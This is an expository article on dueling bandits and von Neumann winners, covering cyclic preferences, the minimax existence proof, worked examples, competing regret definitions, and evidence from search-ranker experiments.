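# Von Neumann winners in dueling bandits: minimising regret when the best choice is a randomised one

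## Duels, cycles and the randomised choice that no option beats

A dueling bandit is a machine learning problem in which an algorithm, the learner, tries to find the best of several options. In each round the learner picks two options and observes only which one wins. The outcome is noisy, so the better option wins more often than not, but not always. The standard application is web search, where an engine can interleave the results of two candidate ranking formulas on one page and see which formula's results attract more clicks.

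An option that beats all the others is the best one. Often no such option exists, because preferences can run in a circle: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Whichever option the learner settles on, another one beats it. But there is always a probability distribution over the options such that a random choice from it wins at least half of its duels, on average, against any single option. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, named such a distribution a von Neumann winner, after the mathematician John von Neumann, whose minimax theorem shows that it exists, and proposed it as the learner's goal.

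### Options, duels and the preference matrix

The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, an older problem modelled on a row of slot machines. The learner pulls one arm per round, receives a numerical reward, and must divide its rounds between arms that have given high rewards so far and arms it knows little about. In 2009, Yue, Broder and colleagues kept this trade-off in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* but replaced the numerical reward with a comparison, so the learner chooses two arms and sees only which one wins.

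A duel between options a and b scores +1 if a wins and −1 if b wins. The margin of a over b, written P(a,b), is the average score. It equals the probability that a wins minus the probability that b wins, so a wins with probability (1 + P(a,b))/2. For example, if P(a,b) = 0.2, a wins 60% of duels on average. With K options, the margins form a K-by-K table called the preference matrix P. The learner starts out knowing none of its entries.

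Swapping the two options flips the sign of the margin, so P(b,a) = −P(a,b), and every option has margin 0 against itself. This makes P a skew-symmetric matrix, and the existence proof below depends on this property. Dudík and colleagues assume nothing else about P.

Many papers use a different scale. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), uses win probabilities between 0 and 1 and measures their distance from one half. A margin of 0.2 on the scale used here is a gap of 0.1 on the survey's, which explains some of the factor-of-two differences between published results.

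The learner may duel an option against itself, which yields no information but is how it commits to a choice. In the analysis by Yue and colleagues, the number of duels needed to tell which of two options is better grows with one over the square of the margin, so a margin of 0.02 takes roughly a hundred times as many duels as a margin of 0.2.

### Why comparisons and not scores

Many qualities are hard to score because they have no natural scale. Yue and colleagues give the taste of food and the perceived quality of search results as examples. A taster can reliably say that one dish is better than another, but would struggle to give either a numerical score. Dudík and colleagues likewise point out that user feedback in search is considerably more reliable as a relative judgement than as an absolute label. In other settings the data are already duels, as when Xbox players are ranked from their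 online matches, an example mentioned by Busa-Fekete and colleagues.

The Bradley–Terry model infers a hidden score for each option from the comparisons. It gives each option a positive strength and lets a beat b with probability equal to a's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. No model of this kind can represent a cycle, because if A scores above B and B above C, then C cannot score above A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when no pair is exactly tied, some score agrees with every majority preference if and only if the preferences contain no cycle.

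### How consistent people produce a cycle

It is tempting to put cycles down to confused judges. They need no confusion at all. Take three voters, each with a perfectly orderly ranking:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. A different pair of voters forms each two-to-one majority, so the three results need not fit a single ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, studied this paradox, which also arises in dueling bandits. Suppose a population is split equally among these three types of voter, and a randomly chosen member judges each duel. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3 and a margin of 1/3.

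A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option with probability above one half. There can be at most one, since two such options would have to beat each other. The three-voter example has none, because for each option there is another that two thirds of the population prefer.

Much of the dueling bandit literature assumes that this case does not arise. Yue and colleagues assumed a complete ordering of the options from best to worst, which is stronger than assuming a Condorcet winner. Later work often assumed only a Condorcet winner, and *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) still relies on that assumption for its guarantees. The assumption is attractive because the learner has only one option to find and can then play it against itself in every later round.

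A Condorcet winner can exist even when some of the options form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give a four-option example in which three options beat each other in a cycle while the fourth beats all of them, with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. A learner could ignore that cycle. A cycle is harmful only when no option ranks above it.

### What goes wrong without a winner

The running example has three options. A beats B by a margin of 0.2, B beats C by 0.4, and C beats A by 0.6, with win probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 respectively. Each entry below is the margin of the row option over the column option.

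| P | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| **B** | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **C** | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

Interleaved Filter, by Yue and colleagues, is one of the original dueling-bandit algorithms. Its simpler version keeps a current candidate and duels it against all remaining options in turn. It discards any option that the candidate clearly beats. If an option clearly beats the candidate, the algorithm makes that option the new candidate and permanently discards the old one.

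If the algorithm starts with A as the candidate, C usually replaces it, because the widest margin tends to show up first. B then beats C, so the algorithm returns B, which loses to A. If it starts with B, C will probably be eliminated first, after which A beats B. The algorithm then returns A, which loses to C four times in five. The answer depends on where the search began, and either answer loses to an option the algorithm discarded. The algorithm is not at fault, since its designers assumed an ordering, but a search for a single champion can go badly wrong when that assumption fails.

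The running example is slightly more cyclic than any population of voters with consistent rankings could be. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so across a population of rankings the three win probabilities add up to at most 2. They add up to exactly 2 in the three-voter example and to 2.1 in the running example. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) uses an equivalent inequality to test whether choices could come from a mixture of consistent rankings. To get the running example, some judges must have cyclic preferences of their own, or something other than a vote must decide the duels. The dueling bandit model allows both. Some individual judges do have cyclic preferences. Song and colleagues took pairs of gambles from experiments in which people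 had chosen intransitively, and found substantial violations in many of the 20 language models they tested as well.

### The von Neumann winner and why it always exists

Now let the learner draw its option at random. Let w be a probability distribution over the K options, with w(a) the probability of drawing a. Then w is a von Neumann winner if

Σₐ w(a) P(a,b) ≥ 0 for every option b.

The sum is the average margin of a random draw from w over the fixed option b. If it is not negative for any b, the draw has at least an even chance against every fixed option. The same holds against a randomised opponent, because the result against such an opponent is an average of the results against fixed options.

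The guarantee holds only on average over draws. In the running example, the draw may well be A, which loses to C with probability 0.8. The guarantee also requires the opposing option to be independent of the draw, because an opponent who sees the draw first can pick an option that beats it.

The existence proof treats P as the payoff table of a game. One player picks a distribution w over the rows, the other picks a distribution u over the columns, and the row player receives

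P(w,u) = Σₐ Σ_b w(a) u(b) P(a,b),

which the column player pays. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game, since one player's gain is the other's loss. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers every finite game of this kind:

max over w of min over u of P(w,u) = min over u of max over w of P(w,u).

The left side is the most the row player can secure if it announces its distribution first and the column player then replies as harmfully as possible. On the right, the column player announces first. Without randomisation, going first is a serious handicap, since a player who announces "rock" loses to "paper". By the theorem, this handicap vanishes once players may announce distributions, so the two sides are equal. Their common value is the value of the game.

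The value of a preference matrix is zero. If both players use the same distribution w, the payoff P(w,w) is zero, because the terms w(a)w(b)P(a,b) and w(b)w(a)P(b,a) cancel for every pair. The column player can therefore copy any w the row player announces and hold the payoff to zero, so the left side of the theorem is at most zero. Likewise, the row player can copy any u the column player announces, so the right side is at least zero. Since the two sides are equal, both are zero.

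Some distribution w reaches the maximum on the left side. Its worst payoff over all u is the value of the game, which is zero, so its payoff against each fixed option b is at least zero. This inequality defines a von Neumann winner. The argument used only skew-symmetry, so every preference matrix has a von Neumann winner, whatever cycles it contains.

If a Condorcet winner c exists, the only von Neumann winner is the strategy that puts all the probability on c. It satisfies the inequality, and any strategy that gives some probability to other options loses to c because those options do. Liu and colleagues prove the converse for games without ties, showing that a single option can be an equilibrium strategy only if it is a Condorcet winner. They also observe that a true mixture in such games needs at least three options. With only two, one option beats the other and therefore beats the mixture.

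### Solving the running example

All three options must receive positive probability here, because the previous argument rules out mixing only two, and any single option loses to another.

Positive weights turn the inequalities into equations. The average of the three column sums, weighted by w itself, is P(w,w), which is zero. None of the column sums is negative, so an average of zero with positive weights forces each of them to be exactly zero. The first two columns then give:

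- against A: 0.6 w(C) − 0.2 w(B) = 0, so w(B) = 3 w(C);
- against B: 0.2 w(A) − 0.4 w(C) = 0, so w(A) = 2 w(C).

The weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 1, or 0.4 : 0.6 : 0.2. Dividing by the total gives w = (1/3, 1/2, 1/6). Each row of the check below shows what the three possible draws contribute against one fixed opponent.

| Opponent | Drawing A (1/3) | Drawing B (1/2) | Drawing C (1/6) | Sum |
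|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| B | +1/15 | 0 | −1/15 | 0 |
| C | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |

A randomised choice can still lose to some options if its probabilities are wrong. The uniform distribution, which picks each option with probability one third, beats A by about 0.13 on average but loses to both B and C by about 0.07.

The numbers 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 are the three margins from the matrix. In any three-option cycle, each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A's weight comes from the margin between B and C, B's from the margin between C and A, and C's from the margin between A and B. C therefore gets the smallest weight, even though it has the most lopsided victory in the table. If C improved further and beat A every time, that margin would rise from 0.6 to 1 and the weights would become (1/4, 5/8, 1/8). C's share would fall and B's would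 rise, because B beats C and would now be more useful for countering it.

The learner's task is therefore harder than finding out who beats whom, because it must also estimate the sizes of the margins. Every three-option cycle without ties has the same pattern of wins, but the von Neumann winner depends on the margins. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which applies the same game to the comparison of AI models, illustrates how a small shift in the mix of people judging can change the equilibrium weights even when the majority still prefers the same option in every pair. When all the margins are small, the learner may need a great many duels to get the weights right. Wrong weights then do little harm, however, since no mixture can lose to any option by more than the largest margin in the table.

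### An older name from voting theory

Voting theorists had the idea decades earlier and call it a "maximal lottery". Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, trace it to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and to Peter Fishburn, who proposed it independently and studied it in more detail in 1984. In the voting version, P(a,b) is the share of voters who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a, and a lottery with the equilibrium probabilities picks the winner. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have each since rediscovered the idea or a variant of it. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) describes it as a randomised analogue of a Condorcet winner, which also describes the von Neumann winner.

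Kreweras's original differs slightly because, as Brandl and colleagues note, it kept only the sign of each margin, so a narrow victory counted as much as a large one. In the running example, this gives ordinary rock-paper-scissors with weights of one third each, and that uniform mixture loses to B and C under the actual margins. Fishburn allowed any transformation of the margins that preserves the change of sign between P(a,b) and P(b,a). One such transformation leaves the margins unchanged and yields the von Neumann winner.

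Brandl and colleagues also report that the maximal lottery is almost always unique. One exception is when every pair of options is exactly tied, in which case every distribution qualifies. When the margins are known, linear programming finds a maximal lottery efficiently. Voting theorists can take the margins as given because the ballots have already been cast. In 2015, Dudík and colleagues added the learning problem, in which the margins are unknown and the learner has to estimate them by playing pairs. Regret measures the loss from the poor pairs it plays while doing so.

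Brandl and colleagues concede that choosing by lottery would be highly controversial for something like a presidential election, where the draw happens once and a risk-averse voter may prefer a sure outcome. They find it more natural where the same group chooses repeatedly, as when coworkers decide each day where to have lunch or an internet radio station picks its next song. A dueling bandit also chooses repeatedly, so over many rounds the results users get approach the averages in the definition.

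## Three ways to measure regret against a randomised opponent

Regret is the total amount by which a learner's choices fall short of some standard over T rounds. Researchers want it to grow more slowly than T, because the average loss per round then shrinks towards zero. If one option beats all the others, that option is the obvious standard. A von Neumann winner is a distribution, and the literature compares a learner with it in three ways: reference regret, dueling regret and Nash regret. They can disagree badly. In the running example, a learner that plays A against itself for 1,000 rounds has a reference regret of 0 and a dueling regret of 600. (All figures here use the true margins in place of the noisy outcomes.)

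### Strong and weak regret: the case of a single best option

Yue and colleagues defined regret for problems that have a best option; call it b*. Let aₜ and bₜ be the two options the learner picks in round t. On the scale of the preference matrix, their strong regret is

½ Σₜ [P(b*,aₜ) + P(b*,bₜ)].

A round has zero regret only if the learner plays b* against itself. Weak regret instead counts only the smaller of b*'s margins over the two chosen options, so it is zero if either option is b*.

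Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, says the choice between strong and weak regret depends on the application. Strong regret is suitable if a poor option spoils the whole pair, and weak regret if only the better option matters. Saad, Carpentier and colleagues, in *On Weak Regret Analysis for Dueling Bandits*, give the example of a service that shows a client two items and lets the client choose, so one good item is enough.

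Exploration also adds little weak regret, since the learner can test other options by dueling them against its best candidate. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, proposed an algorithm called Winner Stays, which keeps a count of wins minus losses for each option and duels the two options with the highest counts. If a Condorcet winner exists, the algorithm's expected weak regret stays below a bound of order K² however long it runs, or K log K if the options have a complete order. Saad and colleagues report that strong regret grows like log T even for the best algorithms, because every test of an inferior option adds to it.

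Authors use the two names inconsistently. The table shows the regret for a single round under several definitions, first when b* beats the two chosen options by margins of 0.2 and 0.6, then when one of the chosen options is b* itself. The first four rows use the half-size margins of the original papers (win probability minus one half).

| Definition | Margins 0.2 and 0.6 | Margins 0 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
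| Strong, as a sum (Yue and colleagues) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Strong, as an average (Saad and colleagues) | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Strong, as the larger margin (Busa-Fekete and colleagues) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weak, as the smaller margin (all three) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Binary strong (*Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*) | 1 | 1 |
| Binary weak (*Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*) | 1 | 0 |

Weak regret does not work well in the running example. No option there beats both of the others, so whichever option is the standard, its smaller margin over a pair of different options is never positive. A learner could play any two different options forever without accumulating weak regret, so the measures below count both picks.

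### Reference regret: the mixture in the winner's place

The obvious repair is to replace the missing b* with a fixed von Neumann winner w:

reference regret = ½ Σₜ [P(w,aₜ) + P(w,bₜ)],

where P(w,b) is the average margin of a random draw from w over option b. Hilgendorf defines regret against a von Neumann winner in this way, and computes w in hindsight from the summed outcomes of all T rounds, so that the definition still makes sense when preferences change over time.

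With fixed preferences the repair fails, because w merely ties with each option in its support (the options to which it gives positive probability). The averaging step that turned the inequalities into equations in the running example works for any preference matrix, so P(w,b) = 0 for every b in the support of w.

In the running example, w = (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) uses all three options, so every sequence of picks has a reference regret of exactly 0 and meets the literal standard of doing as well as the von Neumann winner does against itself. This includes picking A against A for 1,000 rounds, although C beats A by 0.6.

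Reference regret can be positive only for options outside the support. Suppose we add a fourth option D that loses to A, B and C by 0.5 each. The old w, with probability zero on D, is still a von Neumann winner, because it ties the first three options and beats D by 0.5. Each pick of D adds 0.25 to the regret. Over 1,000 rounds, the regret is 500 for playing D against itself, 250 for playing D against A, 125 for picking all four options equally often, and still 0 for playing A against itself.

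Low reference regret is therefore evidence that the learner has stopped picking D, but not that it mixes A, B and C in sensible proportions. Choosing a different von Neumann winner as the reference, when there are several, does not help. If w and w′ are both winners, P(w,w′) and P(w′,w) are both non-negative and add up to zero, so w ties every option that w′ uses. Reference regret can therefore be positive only for options that no winner uses.

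### Dueling regret: the best challenger in hindsight

Dudík and colleagues keep the sum over both picks but let any option serve as the standard:

dueling regret = max over k of ½ Σₜ [P(k,aₜ) + P(k,bₜ)].

After the last round, we find the single option k that would have done best against all the learner's picks. The learner does well if k would have gained little against them.

| Picks over 1,000 rounds | Challenger A | Challenger B | Challenger C | Dueling regret |
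|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | −200 | 600 | 600 |
| A, B and C equally often | −133 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| A, B and C in the ratio 2 : 3 : 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The challenger has to stay the same in all rounds. If it could change, the regret would be 0.6 for every pick of A (against C), 0.2 for every pick of B (against A) and 0.4 for every pick of C (against B). Picking at the winner's frequencies would then give a regret of about 367 over 1,000 rounds, while always picking B would give only 200. A learner minimising this regret would settle on B, whose worst defeat is the smallest, and keep losing to A.

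When preferences are fixed, dueling regret depends only on how often the learner picks each option. Let f(a) be the share of the 2T picks that went to option a. Grouping equal picks together gives

½ Σₜ [P(k,aₜ) + P(k,bₜ)] = T Σₐ f(a) P(k,a) = T · P(k,f),

so dueling regret is T times the largest margin by which any option beats the mixture f. This has some useful consequences:

- Dueling regret cannot be negative. Some option does at least as well against f as f does against itself, which is zero.
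- It is never smaller than reference regret, which equals T · P(w,f) and so averages T · P(k,f) over the challengers k in w instead of taking the best one.
- Dividing it by T shows how close f is to a von Neumann winner. Dudík and colleagues call a distribution an ε-approximate von Neumann winner if no option beats it by more than ε. Equal shares in the running example give ε = 0.067, which means a win rate of at least 46.7% against any fixed option.

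Fixing k = b* in the formula gives the strong regret of Yue and colleagues, so dueling regret is at least as large. Dudík and colleagues state that the two agree up to constant factors under the older paper's assumptions. One of these is strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a ranks above b and b above c, then a's margin over c is at least as large as both a's margin over b and b's margin over c. Under this assumption, no challenger does better against any pick than b* does, so the two regrets are equal on the scale used here.

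A Condorcet winner alone does not guarantee that strong regret and dueling regret are equal. If the fourth option in the running example were instead E, which beats A, B and C by 0.1 each, playing A for 1,000 rounds would give a strong regret of 100, because E beats A by 0.1, but a dueling regret of 600, because C beats A by 0.6. If Δ is the smallest margin by which b* beats another option, dueling regret is at most strong regret divided by Δ, since no challenger's margin exceeds 1 and no challenger beats b*. For a given preference matrix, the two therefore grow at the same rate in T, but dueling regret can be many times larger when Δ is small.

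### When the learner needs real randomness

Because only frequencies matter, a learner that knows w can keep its dueling regret very small without randomising. If it repeats the sequence A, A, B, B, B, C, playing each option against itself, its dueling regret never exceeds 1.2 and is 0.4 after 1,000 rounds. Drawing both options independently from w in every round gives a slightly higher regret, about 7 on average, because random variation moves the frequencies away from w. For the same reason, uniform draws give a regret of about 72 instead of 67.

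How the options are paired does not matter either. Repeating the duels A–B, A–B and B–C gives the same frequencies as the longer sequence, and unlike duels of an option against itself, these duels give information about the margins.

A predictable sequence is no longer safe if preferences can change. Dudík and colleagues allow a different preference matrix Pₜ in each round and replace P with Pₜ in the formula. Suppose an adversary knows the six-step rotation and sets each round's preferences so that the scheduled option loses every duel against the other two. Option C, which the rotation plays in only 166 of the 1,000 rounds, would have won in the other 834, so dueling regret is 834. An adversary who must set the preferences before a random draw cannot target the chosen option. The learner still has to adapt its probabilities, because w may no longer be a winner, but Dudík and colleagues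 prove that a randomised algorithm can make dueling regret grow more slowly than T even when preferences change.

The rotation is just as vulnerable to an opponent who chooses the other side of the duel. An opponent who has noticed the pattern answers A with C, B with A and C with B, and wins by about 367 over 1,000 rounds. If the choices are instead drawn independently from w, the opponent gains nothing by watching earlier rounds.

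Randomness also matters when a developer stops the learning and deploys the result. If the learner has been rotating through the options in a cycle, deploying its last pick means deploying an option that loses to another one. It is safer to draw at random from the learner's past picks each time, which amounts to deploying f. If the algorithm keeps a probability distribution in every round, the developer can average those distributions instead. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, distinguish this average-iterate convergence from last-iterate convergence, in which the current distribution approaches an equilibrium. The paper proves last-iterate convergence for its algorithm only when a pure equilibrium exists, which in a dueling bandit corresponds to a Condorcet winner. In a game with cycles, low regret alone is not a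 reason to trust the final distribution.

### Nash regret and external regret: one player's side of the duel

Dueling regret adds up both picks, as is natural when the learner makes both. In many games somebody else makes one of them, and the learner can answer only for its own side. Nash regret compares the learner's total reward with the value of the game, which an equilibrium strategy secures on average against any opponent. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, writes it as

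Nash regret = T · v − E[Σₜ rₜ],

where v is the value of the game, rₜ is the learner's reward in round t and E denotes the expected value. In a preference game v is zero, so a learner that picks aₜ against an opponent's bₜ has a Nash regret equal to the expected value of −Σₜ P(aₜ,bₜ). Put simply, it is the total margin by which the learner loses.

O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, call this measure "regret" and analyse a single player who does not control the opponent. Lin (2025), in *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, credits the definition to them and calls it Nash regret. In Zhang's model, the opponent may know the whole matrix and see the learner's probabilities before replying, but not the action drawn.

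In an ordinary dueling bandit the learner picks both options, so the two sides' Nash regrets add up to zero however well or badly it plays. The first side's Nash regret is −Σₜ P(aₜ,bₜ) and the second side's is −Σₜ P(bₜ,aₜ), which is its negative because P is skew-symmetric. If the learner plays A against C for 1,000 rounds, for example, one side has a Nash regret of 600 and the other has −600.

O'Donoghue et al. and Lin both report absolute regret when an algorithm plays against itself, dropping the sign so that positive and negative values cannot cancel. Absolute regret shows how lopsided the duels are, but it cannot replace dueling regret, because an algorithm that always duels A against A also has an absolute regret of zero.

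The measure becomes informative with an outside opponent. In the last column below, the opponent knows the margins and the learner's method and always gives the most damaging reply. In the first two columns, the learner uses the same method for both picks.

| Learner's method, 1,000 rounds | Reference regret | Dueling regret | Nash regret, worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 600 | 600 |
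| Uniform random draws | 0 | about 72 | 67 |
| Rotation A, A, B, B, B, C | 0 | 0.4 | 367 |
| Random draws from w | 0 | about 7 | 0 |

Only the rotation has low dueling regret and high Nash regret, because an opponent who pays attention to its order can exploit it, while a fixed challenger cannot.

External regret uses a different standard for the same player. It compares the learner's reward with that of the best fixed option against the opponent's actual picks:

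external regret = max over k of Σₜ P(k,bₜ) − Σₜ P(aₜ,bₜ).

*On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) defines the two measures and shows that Nash regret never exceeds the other. This holds because an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game against any sequence of opposing picks, and the best choice in hindsight earns at least as much as the equilibrium strategy.

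Nash regret and external regret can differ widely. Suppose the opponent always picks B. A learner that draws from w breaks even on average, so its Nash regret is 0, but it would have gained 200 by always playing A, so its external regret is 200. If the learner always plays A, its external regret is 0 and its Nash regret is −200. Nash regret does not penalise the first learner for missing the gain of 200, which is reasonable if the aim is safety against any opponent but less so if the opponents are weak.

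Maiti and colleagues argue that Nash regret is the better measure for two self-interested players. Using rock-paper-scissors, they show that for any learner with suitably low external regret, they can construct an opponent that forces this regret up to at least the order of √T but loses to the learner by an amount proportional to T. The learner's external regret therefore grows even though it is winning comfortably. They compare the opponent to a firm that inflicts regret on its rival by giving up market share, and ends with 25% of the market when equilibrium play would have secured it half. They also object that the best fixed option in hindsight is a changing benchmark, because an adaptive opponent's choices depend on what the learner did, whereas the value of the game is fixed.

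This criticism applies when the two sides are rivals. When one learner controls both, it has no reason to sacrifice either side. External regret then has an advantage over Nash regret because the two sides' external regrets do not cancel, and half their sum is an upper bound on dueling regret.

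## Search-engine rankers: how often no single winner exists, and what other targets offer

A learner doesn't need to randomise if it can count on a Condorcet winner. Dudík and colleagues tested how often one exists among search rankers, the formulas that order documents in answer to a query. In their data, a Condorcet winner becomes rarer as the number of rankers grows. When there is none, the von Neumann winner seldom mixes more than three rankers.

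### The experiment on 136 rankers

The data come from MSLR, a Microsoft collection in which expert annotators judged how relevant documents are to queries. It includes 136 ranking features, such as PageRank, a score based on the links between web pages. The experiment treats each feature as a separate ranker.

In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues compared rankers by interleaving their results and simulating users' clicks. They ran 400,000 comparisons for each of the 9,180 pairs, enough to estimate most margins to within about 0.003.

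The simulated user follows an "informational" click model, which represents someone reading up on a broad topic who keeps looking at results even after finding a good one. Dudík and colleagues consider this more realistic than the "perfect" model of an earlier experiment, in which the user examines every document in the list.

Zoghi and colleagues then drew 10,000 random subsets of each size from 1 to 136 and counted those with a Condorcet winner. Two rankers always have one unless they tie exactly, but the share of subsets with a winner falls rapidly as the subsets grow, and the full set of 136 has none. Dudík and colleagues conclude that assuming a Condorcet winner exists is too unreliable to be practical. They expect the assumption to be even less reliable when the options are whole policies that choose a ranking for each user, because a policy class can be very large and diverse.

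They also looked at the von Neumann winners of more than a million matrices sampled in this way. The vast majority had a support of one or three rankers, fewer than 0.03% had a support of five, and none had more than five. A support of one means that a Condorcet winner exists, so when there is no single winner, it is usually because the strongest rankers form a three-way cycle. Some later algorithms use small supports to lower their regret.

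### Why supports have an odd size

It is no accident that the common sizes are 1, 3 and 5. A von Neumann winner ties with every option in its own support. If P_S is the part of the preference matrix that covers only the s options in the support, and w_S is the list of their weights, the ties amount to the equation

P_S w_S = 0.

For a square matrix A, the equation Ax = 0 has a solution other than all zeros only if the determinant of A is zero. A skew-symmetric matrix of odd size always has determinant zero. Exchanging a matrix's rows and columns leaves its determinant unchanged, while flipping the sign of every entry in an s × s matrix multiplies the determinant by (−1)^s, which is −1 when s is odd. Both operations turn a skew-symmetric matrix into the same matrix, so its determinant equals its own negative and must be zero.

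Nothing forces this when s is even. For two options with margin m, the determinant is m², which is zero only if they tie. For four options, it is the square of

P(1,2)P(3,4) − P(1,3)P(2,4) + P(1,4)P(2,3),

and estimated margins will practically never make this expression exactly zero. Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proves the general result: if a symmetric zero-sum game has only one optimal strategy, that strategy has an odd support. The observation behind it goes back to Kaplansky in 1945.

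A support with an even number of options therefore depends on a coincidence among the margins, which a tiny change can destroy. *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* (2026) gives an example with four options, shown here with its payoffs halved so that they are valid margins. Options 1 and 2 tie, as do options 3 and 4. Option 1 loses to 3 by 0.5 and beats 4 by 1, while option 2 beats 3 by 1 and loses to 4 by 0.5. Any mixture of options 1 and 2 that gives each at least one third is a von Neumann winner. If option 1 gains even a tiny advantage over option 2, the only remaining winner puts about 2/3 of the weight on option 1, about 1/3 on option 2 and a tiny amount on option 3. The support grows from two options to three, although the learner's behaviour hardly changes.

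Brandl also calculates how large the support would tend to be if the margins were random, for example independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Every odd-sized set of options is then equally likely to be the support, so the average support contains half of the options. With 20 options that average is 10, and only about 3% of games have a support of five or fewer. The MSLR subsets contained up to 136 rankers, but their supports never contained more than five. The rankers must therefore be largely ordered, with a few strong ones at the top that sometimes form a cycle.

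### How far the evidence reaches

The million matrices provide less evidence than a million independent ones would, because they are all pieces of one 136-by-136 table. The larger pieces are nearly identical; for example, there are only 136 ways to choose 135 rankers. Each ranker is also a single feature, whereas a search company would normally compare finished systems that combine many features.

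The choice of simulated user also strongly affects how often a Condorcet winner exists. Zoghi and colleagues report that the full set of rankers has one under both the perfect model and a "navigational" model, which imitates someone looking for one particular page. Every subset that includes this winner also has a Condorcet winner, so at least 74% of the subsets of size 100 have one. Zoghi and colleagues suspect that the informational user produces more cycles because it explores more of the list. The experiment is good evidence that cycles can be common in ranker comparison, but it cannot measure how common they are among real users.

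Research on elections also points to smaller supports, though it is more favourable to the Condorcet assumption. Brandl and colleagues cite a summary of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that Condorcet's paradox is possible but probably not widespread. They also cite simulations by Brandt and Seedig with 15 voters whose preferences depend on their positions in a political space, in which the probability of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three alternatives to 59% with 50. Under several models of how voters' preferences arise, the support contained fewer than four alternatives on average, with up to 30 available.

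The more recent *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* computes the von Neumann winner for a group of language models from votes on LMArena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. With all the votes pooled, the winner puts all its probability on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which therefore beat every other model in the group. A learner facing these pooled votes would not have needed a mixture. Together, these studies suggest that the need for randomisation varies by application, and that the mixture usually contains few options where one is needed.

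### The Copeland winner: one option, found quickly

A Copeland winner, an option that beats the most others, is an alternative to randomising when there is no Condorcet winner. At least one always exists, and a company can install it as its only ranker. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the Copeland winner.

A Copeland winner is also quick to find. Zoghi and colleagues define a round's regret by how far the chosen options fall short of the best Copeland score, where an option's score is the share of the other options that it beats. Their Copeland Confidence Bound algorithm keeps a high and a low estimate of every win probability. It picks an option that could still be a Copeland winner if the high estimates were right, and duels it against an opponent likely to show that it isn't one. For each weak option, the algorithm gradually builds a shortlist of opponents that beat it, just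 long enough to rule it out. It can then reject the option again by testing it against only the shortlist.

Earlier methods that did not need a Condorcet winner had regret of order K² log T. The shortlists reduce this to K² + K log T if there are few Copeland winners and each of them loses to few options. A second algorithm, for large K, has regret of order K log K · log T. In an experiment on five MSLR rankers without a Condorcet winner, the regret of RUCB, which relies on one, grew in proportion to T. Copeland Confidence Bound had the lowest regret of the methods compared.

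These guarantees assume there are no ties, and they weaken as the relevant margins shrink. A Copeland score counts a margin of 0.001 as a full win, and telling which way such a margin points takes on the order of a million duels. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2021) notes that nobody can learn the Copeland winner without assuming a minimum gap. Small errors matter less for a von Neumann winner, because misjudging a tiny margin adds at most a tiny average loss.

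### The Borda winner: simple to estimate, costly to confirm

An option's Borda score is its chance of beating an opponent drawn uniformly at random, and the Borda winner is the option with the highest score. The learner can estimate a score by dueling the option against random opponents and recording how often it wins, without working out every pairing. The score also makes sense when preferences change, since the learner can add up each option's scores over all rounds and compare the totals.

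Saha and colleagues study this changing case. Their algorithm draws both options from a distribution that gradually shifts towards high scorers but always gives every option some chance of being chosen. Its expected regret, measured in Borda scores, is at most 6(K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3). They prove that no algorithm can improve on K^(1/3)T^(2/3) by more than logarithmic factors.

This rate is slow because the information may lie in the wrong place. Two good options may do equally well against strong opponents and differ only in how well they beat a poor one. To tell them apart, the learner has to keep playing the poor option, and each such round adds a fixed amount of regret. Saha and colleagues show that for a small difference ε in scores, some problem forces a regret of at least the order of

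min(εT, K/ε²).

The first term is the regret from never finding the better option, and the second is the regret incurred while finding it. Both equal K^(1/3)T^(2/3) when ε = (K/T)^(1/3). In an ordinary bandit, an algorithm can achieve regret of order √T even when rewards change arbitrarily. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. If one option's average score always exceeds the rest by Δ, regret falls to order K/Δ², up to logarithmic factors, compared with K/Δ for an ordinary bandit.

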